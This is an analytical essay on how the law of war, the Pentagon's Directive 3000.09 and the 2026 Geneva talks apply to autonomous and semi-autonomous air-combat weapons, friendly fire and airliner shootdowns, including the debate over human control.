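The *Gettysburg* and the Patriot batteries in Iraq fired on their own side. The law of war doesn't prohibit this when it is an honest mistake. It mainly protects civilians and people who can no longer fight. Militaries deal with friendly fire through their own orders, training and weapons policy. The best-known policy on autonomy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which President Trump ordered the department to update in June 2026. States have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to start drafting an international instrument, but left open whether it will be binding.

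### What the law of war requires before a shot

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not ratified it, but its core rules on targeting are widely regarded as customary law, which binds every state.

Attackers may aim only at military objectives. Under Article 52, an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. This definition covers an enemy fighter but not an ordinary airliner. The crews that shot down airliners in 1988 and 2020 seem to have believed they were firing at a military threat. In such cases the legal question is usually whether the crew did enough to check what the aircraft was.

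Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. States usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

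The Protocol is a little looser about fighting in the air. Its detailed list of precautions applies to attacks on the ground and to air combat that may endanger people below. For other air combat, it requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, which lawyers generally read as slightly less demanding. The difference probably matters little for airliners, because checking whether a track is an airliner is one of the most basic precautions.

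How far an operator can carry out the duty to cancel an attack depends on the weapon. A Delilah operator can still cancel late in the flight, while someone who has launched a Harpy without a data link can't cancel at all. No rule requires weapons to be recallable, but the duty to choose weapons carefully partly makes up for this. If a commander has both Harpy and Harop, Harop's data link is working and there are homes near the radar, sending Harpy would be hard to justify. If the enemy is jamming the link, the choice is much less clear.

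### How a drone wingman changes what is feasible

Which checks are feasible depends partly on how much time and safety the attacker has, so new equipment can raise the legal standard. Suppose an uncrewed fighter flies 40 km ahead of a crewed one, and an unidentified aircraft is closing on them at 500 metres a second. The pilot in the rear has 80 seconds longer than the drone before getting equally close. A pilot alone at the front might reasonably fire after one hurried check. With the extra time, the same pilot can repeat the IFF query, ask a controller and find out whether an airline corridor runs nearby. Because those checks have become feasible, the law now requires them. The drone could also fly closer for a better look without putting a crew at risk.

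It seems right to treat time as lawyers usually treat precision bombs. A commander who has the bombs doesn't always have to use them, but must do so where that is feasible and would spare civilians. An air force could object that it bought the drone to gain an advantage, and that the law shouldn't turn every advantage into a new duty. Lawyers have had much the same argument about precision bombs, and this rule is the usual answer.

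The more practical objection is that the pilot may not have the extra time. Checking requests from four drones at once, as in the earlier example, would take all 80 seconds. But the air force would have created that shortage itself by choosing to give one pilot four drones. The shortage probably should not count as a full excuse, though no court seems to have ruled on the point.

### Reviews and responsibility

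Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policies. These reviews can identify a weapon that can't be aimed at all, but lawyers do them before anyone knows where the weapon will be used, and a Harpy that is lawful to use over an empty desert may be unlawful over a city such as Lahore.

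Legal reviews may also be getting faster. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a Pentagon announcement that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the necessary information. The memorandum does not change the rules on using these weapons in operations. Ten days may well be enough to review a gun that fires at small drones near a base, but it seems short for software that learned to recognise its targets from data, because the reviewers have to understand when it fails.

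When an attack goes wrong, the state is responsible for what its forces did, whether or not software chose the target. Convicting a person is much harder, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murdering the people on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, for helping to obtain and deploy the missile launcher. The court thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but this didn't help the defendants, because they were not lawful combatants and had no right to shoot down any aircraft. A state's soldiers who made the same mistake would probably not have committed murder.

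Campaigners worry that autonomous weapons will widen this gap in accountability. If a Harpy hit a weather radar because an engineer had stored the wrong signal, the user would have launched it in good faith and the engineer would not have attacked anyone. The worry is reasonable, but human approval doesn't close the gap. A person approved the shot at the Tornado in 2003, and CENTCOM found no negligence.

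### Directive 3000.09: judgment and testing

The law of war applies to any weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) adds requirements for weapons that perform some functions autonomously. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That standard is less strict than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of a single weapon. In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. Someone who studied the map carefully at 8 p.m. and launched a Harpy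 NG could therefore have met the standard for an attack at 5 a.m.

The testing rules have more substance. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also complete its attacks within a period and area that match its commander's intent, or else break off or get more input from an operator. If the US Navy applies this rule to LRASM, a missile that can't find its ship within the intended area shouldn't keep searching without more input from an operator. The limits on a Harpy could still be very wide, since a commander may intend a nine-hour patrol.

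The directive also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, with "transparent feedback on system status". The *Gettysburg*'s crew lacked such feedback when their IFF kept failing. The Navy doesn't seem to have explained how it applies the rule to a system as old as Aegis. Operators must also learn the limits of a system's autonomy, which the Patriot crews of 2003 had little chance to do. These requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and they seem more relevant to most of the cases that went wrong than the directive's better-known rule on senior review.

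### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

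A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This could hinder the overnight software updates that Shield AI hopes for. Small updates wouldn't need approval from three senior officials, but they would still need testing to show that the safety features work. The directive encourages automating these tests.

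The main exemptions from senior review are:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones.
- **Supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles.** An operator must be able to intervene, the targets must be equipment (the directive's word is "materiel"), and the purpose must be local defence against attacks that are time-critical or come in large numbers.
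- **Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels** that are deployed on operations, again only against equipment.
- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment**, such as jammers.

The table applies these rules as if the United States were deciding today whether to develop each weapon, although several of the weapons are foreign or older than the directive.

| Weapon and use | Probable category | Senior review? |
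|---|---|---|
| AIM-120 fired at a track the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| LRASM sent after one ship | Semi-autonomous, by the Navy's own label | No, but a wide search on old information would strain the label |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Yes |
| Harop | Semi-autonomous if an operator picks every target | Only if it also has a mode for attacking radars by itself |
| Interceptor drone sent after a target its operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
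| Robotic gun that fires at drones around a base, with a supervisor | Supervised autonomous | No, exempt as base defence |
| Patriot in automatic mode, protecting a base | Supervised autonomous | No, exempt as base defence |
| Aegis firing by preset rules to protect a ship | Supervised autonomous | No, exempt as ship defence |
| Drone that hunts for trucks or soldiers without a link | Autonomous | Yes |
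| Uncrewed fighter whose operator chooses each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Uncrewed fighter that attacks any hostile aircraft in an area | Autonomous | Yes, unless it qualifies as supervised defence |

The exemption for defending bases and ships makes sense because a ship's crew may have eight seconds to deal with a fast missile, and hundreds of people could die if the weapon had to wait for approval. The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment, so a base gun that selected approaching soldiers as targets would need the review. But aircraft count as equipment even with people inside. The exempt category therefore includes the systems involved in some of the worst mistakes in air defence, although a person made the decision to fire in several of those cases.

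The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for bases. It doesn't mention local defence, or attacks that are time-critical or come in large numbers. It would clearly cover an uncrewed fighter that shoots down a missile heading for it, and perhaps one that fires first at a jet 80 km away because the jet might attack it. Almost any air-to-air shot can look like defence from one side, so a lenient reading could let a supervised uncrewed fighter choose its own targets without senior review. Only the Air Force's promise about its own programme currently rules this out. A sentence limiting the exemption to attacks already under way would close the gap.

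It is unclear how much effect the review has had. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. The lack of reviews could mean that the policy discouraged anyone from proposing weapons that would need one, or that programme managers described their weapons as semi-autonomous. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this provision and the vagueness of the directive's key terms.

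The directive doesn't cover some of the weapons and software used in modern air combat. It excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, so a quadcopter that a pilot steers by video all the way to its target may not be covered. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, and software that only recommends targets probably falls in that group. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would cover a targeting database like Lavender, but almost any military computer network could then need a weapons review. The definition would therefore have to be narrower than "software that affects targeting".

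### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that.

The memorandum doesn't specify what should change. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests quicker approvals. It also requires AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, that definition is stricter than the current directive, because nobody can monitor or correct a munition that flies for nine hours without a data link. The drafters were probably thinking about AI models in general rather than this case, but anyone who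 wants the new directive to require a data link could cite the president's memorandum.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that an enemy might deliberately trigger an accident. He thought an enemy could do this to make a host country stop American forces from using its bases or airspace.

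The United States relies on bases in the Gulf, and an American weapon that shot down a host country's airliner could do more political damage than the loss of several jets. Faster approval doesn't necessarily make such a shootdown more likely, and slow approval can also lead to aircraft losses by delaying better identification systems. The risk depends on which steps the Pentagon cuts, and tests against deception would be among the worst to lose.

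The Pentagon had not published a new version of Directive 3000.09 by the end of September, according to a *Washington Post* report that UNIAN summarised. As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the 2023 version still seems to be the latest one public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a new text without releasing it. The defence committees in Congress should eventually find out, because a law passed for 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify them of any change to the directive within 30 days and give the reasons.

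Congress has otherwise concentrated on information and organisation. The Pentagon must report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. If it waives the senior review, it must notify the defence committees within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. These rules can expose bad decisions only after the Pentagon has made them.

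National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 that would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line. The Pentagon is already preparing its own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants it to start operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange" (making the enemy spend more than the United States does). The mission statement doesn't mention human control. This may not mean much, since mission statements are short, but the new command would have strong reasons to want quick approvals.

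Pentagon staff may not be able to keep up with the directive's requirements. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. But the findings matter because the directive relies on monitoring after fielding to catch software that stops working when conditions change.

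Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a 2026 conference that the military needs "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. Under the 2023 directive, a new autonomous weapon needs three approvals before development, including Michael's.

The Pentagon has also fought over these limits with one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. In February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon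 Systems* (2026).

### Geneva: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2023 the states in the UN talks told a group of government experts (GGE) to work out the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a draft, known as the rolling text, that changed after each session. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the American definition. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according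 to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament monitoring group. By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

The experts held their last session in early September 2026. The *Washington Post*, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that the United States and Russia spent about 15 hours changing the text in a closed meeting. The changes removed a reference to ethical considerations and requirements that autonomous systems work predictably and reliably and that a person check AI-identified targets before an attack. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the same report. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

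A reasonable objection to the rule on checking targets is that, if applied to every weapon, it would have made Patriot's automatic mode unlawful even against a salvo of ballistic missiles. Countries with navies would also reject it for the guns that protect their ships. An exception for defence against incoming munitions, similar to the one in the US directive, could have solved both problems.

Removing "predictably" and "reliably" is harder to explain on military grounds. The Pentagon's AI principles and Trump's memorandum both require reliable systems, so the American delegation presumably didn't want unreliable weapons. It may have feared that other countries would use the words to challenge American weapons in public, or that a loose standard in an international text would later become law. The published accounts don't give the delegation's reasons, so this is a guess.

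In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The CCW's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, held every few years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch treaty negotiations.

The most detailed account of the week is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but he describes the changes in wording step by step:

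- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text.
- On Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
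- By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The expert group will recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of binding rules was "not closed", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners called the mandate watered down.

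Nakamitsu is right that the decision is a step forward, since the experts' earlier task was only to list elements of an instrument. But the same states will still have a veto in 2028. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that around 100 countries want binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Løvold's account of the last night is mostly about Russia, despite its headline, and the head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. American influence is easier to see in September. Washington may have been content to let Moscow do the objecting in November, but nobody has shown this.

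The United States doesn't support a ban. It argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. It prefers voluntary commitments, such as a 2023 declaration on the military use of AI that 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. The accuracy argument fits some air combat weapons fairly well, since software that distinguishes a destroyer from a ferry protects the ferry. But accuracy is a reason to test weapons properly, which a treaty could also require.

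Supporters of a treaty want to ban only some autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross would prohibit unpredictable ones and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its rules would make the drones that reportedly hunted soldiers near Chasiv Yar illegal, but would allow a gun that shoots down drones over a base, with restrictions. Harpy would be harder to classify, because it attacks equipment but its user can't predict which radar it will hit. It might count as unpredictable on a nine-hour patrol over a city but not on a ten-minute patrol over a known battery, so negotiators would have to decide whether to regulate the weapon itself or how it is used.

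A group of willing states could also write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to produce a ban. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons would bind few of the countries that make or use such weapons for air combat, at least at first, though it could still make some governments hesitate to buy or host them. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, on the risk of waiting for a wider agreement: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

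### Control, judgment or command

Much of the argument in Geneva is about which phrase should describe the human role. The experts spent part of their September 2025 session on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a compromise between "meaningful human control" and the American standard. They disagreed about what the new phrase meant.

Opponents of "meaningful human control" say that nobody can define it. Just Security describes it as no less ambiguous than the American phrase. A strict reading would ban automatic ship defenses, while a loose one would allow nearly any weapon with an off switch. Another worry is that a government could meet the standard just by adding an approval button, as the twenty-second checks in Gaza suggest.

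The phrase "meaningful human control" is useful because it directs attention to the particular attack. A Patriot crew that can't see the wider air picture doesn't have meaningful control over a shot, regardless of what its commander decided beforehand. Bode and Watts's conditions (understanding the system, understanding the situation, and being able to question the machine) show that the phrase can be made specific. These conditions would be difficult to meet during a missile attack, so a treaty based on them would need an exception for such attacks.

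"Appropriate judgment" covers those defensive cases without an exception. It also recognizes that decisions made before launch can matter more than supervision afterwards. But it sets no minimum, so a government can describe almost any use of almost any weapon as appropriate, and outsiders cannot show that it is wrong. Better wording would help less than a few measurable limits, such as a maximum patrol time, a maximum area, and a rule that approval lapses if the link fails before the weapon has found its target. A country could accept such limits under either phrase.

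Another proposal is to replace "control" with "human command". A commander sets the goal and the limits, delegates the rest, and is responsible for the result, without controlling each shot a soldier fires. The term suits uncrewed fighters, whose supervisors will give orders more often than they steer, and it makes clear that someone remains responsible. Armed forces can also accept it more easily because it describes what they already do.

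The comparison with soldiers fails when the situation changes. A pilot who reaches the target area and finds an airliner there can refuse to fire, or call back and ask. A missile will do that only if someone has built it to detect the airliner. The Patriot shootdown of 2 April 2003 may be the clearest warning. In Hawley's account, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready was in command but didn't realise that the order would fire the missiles.
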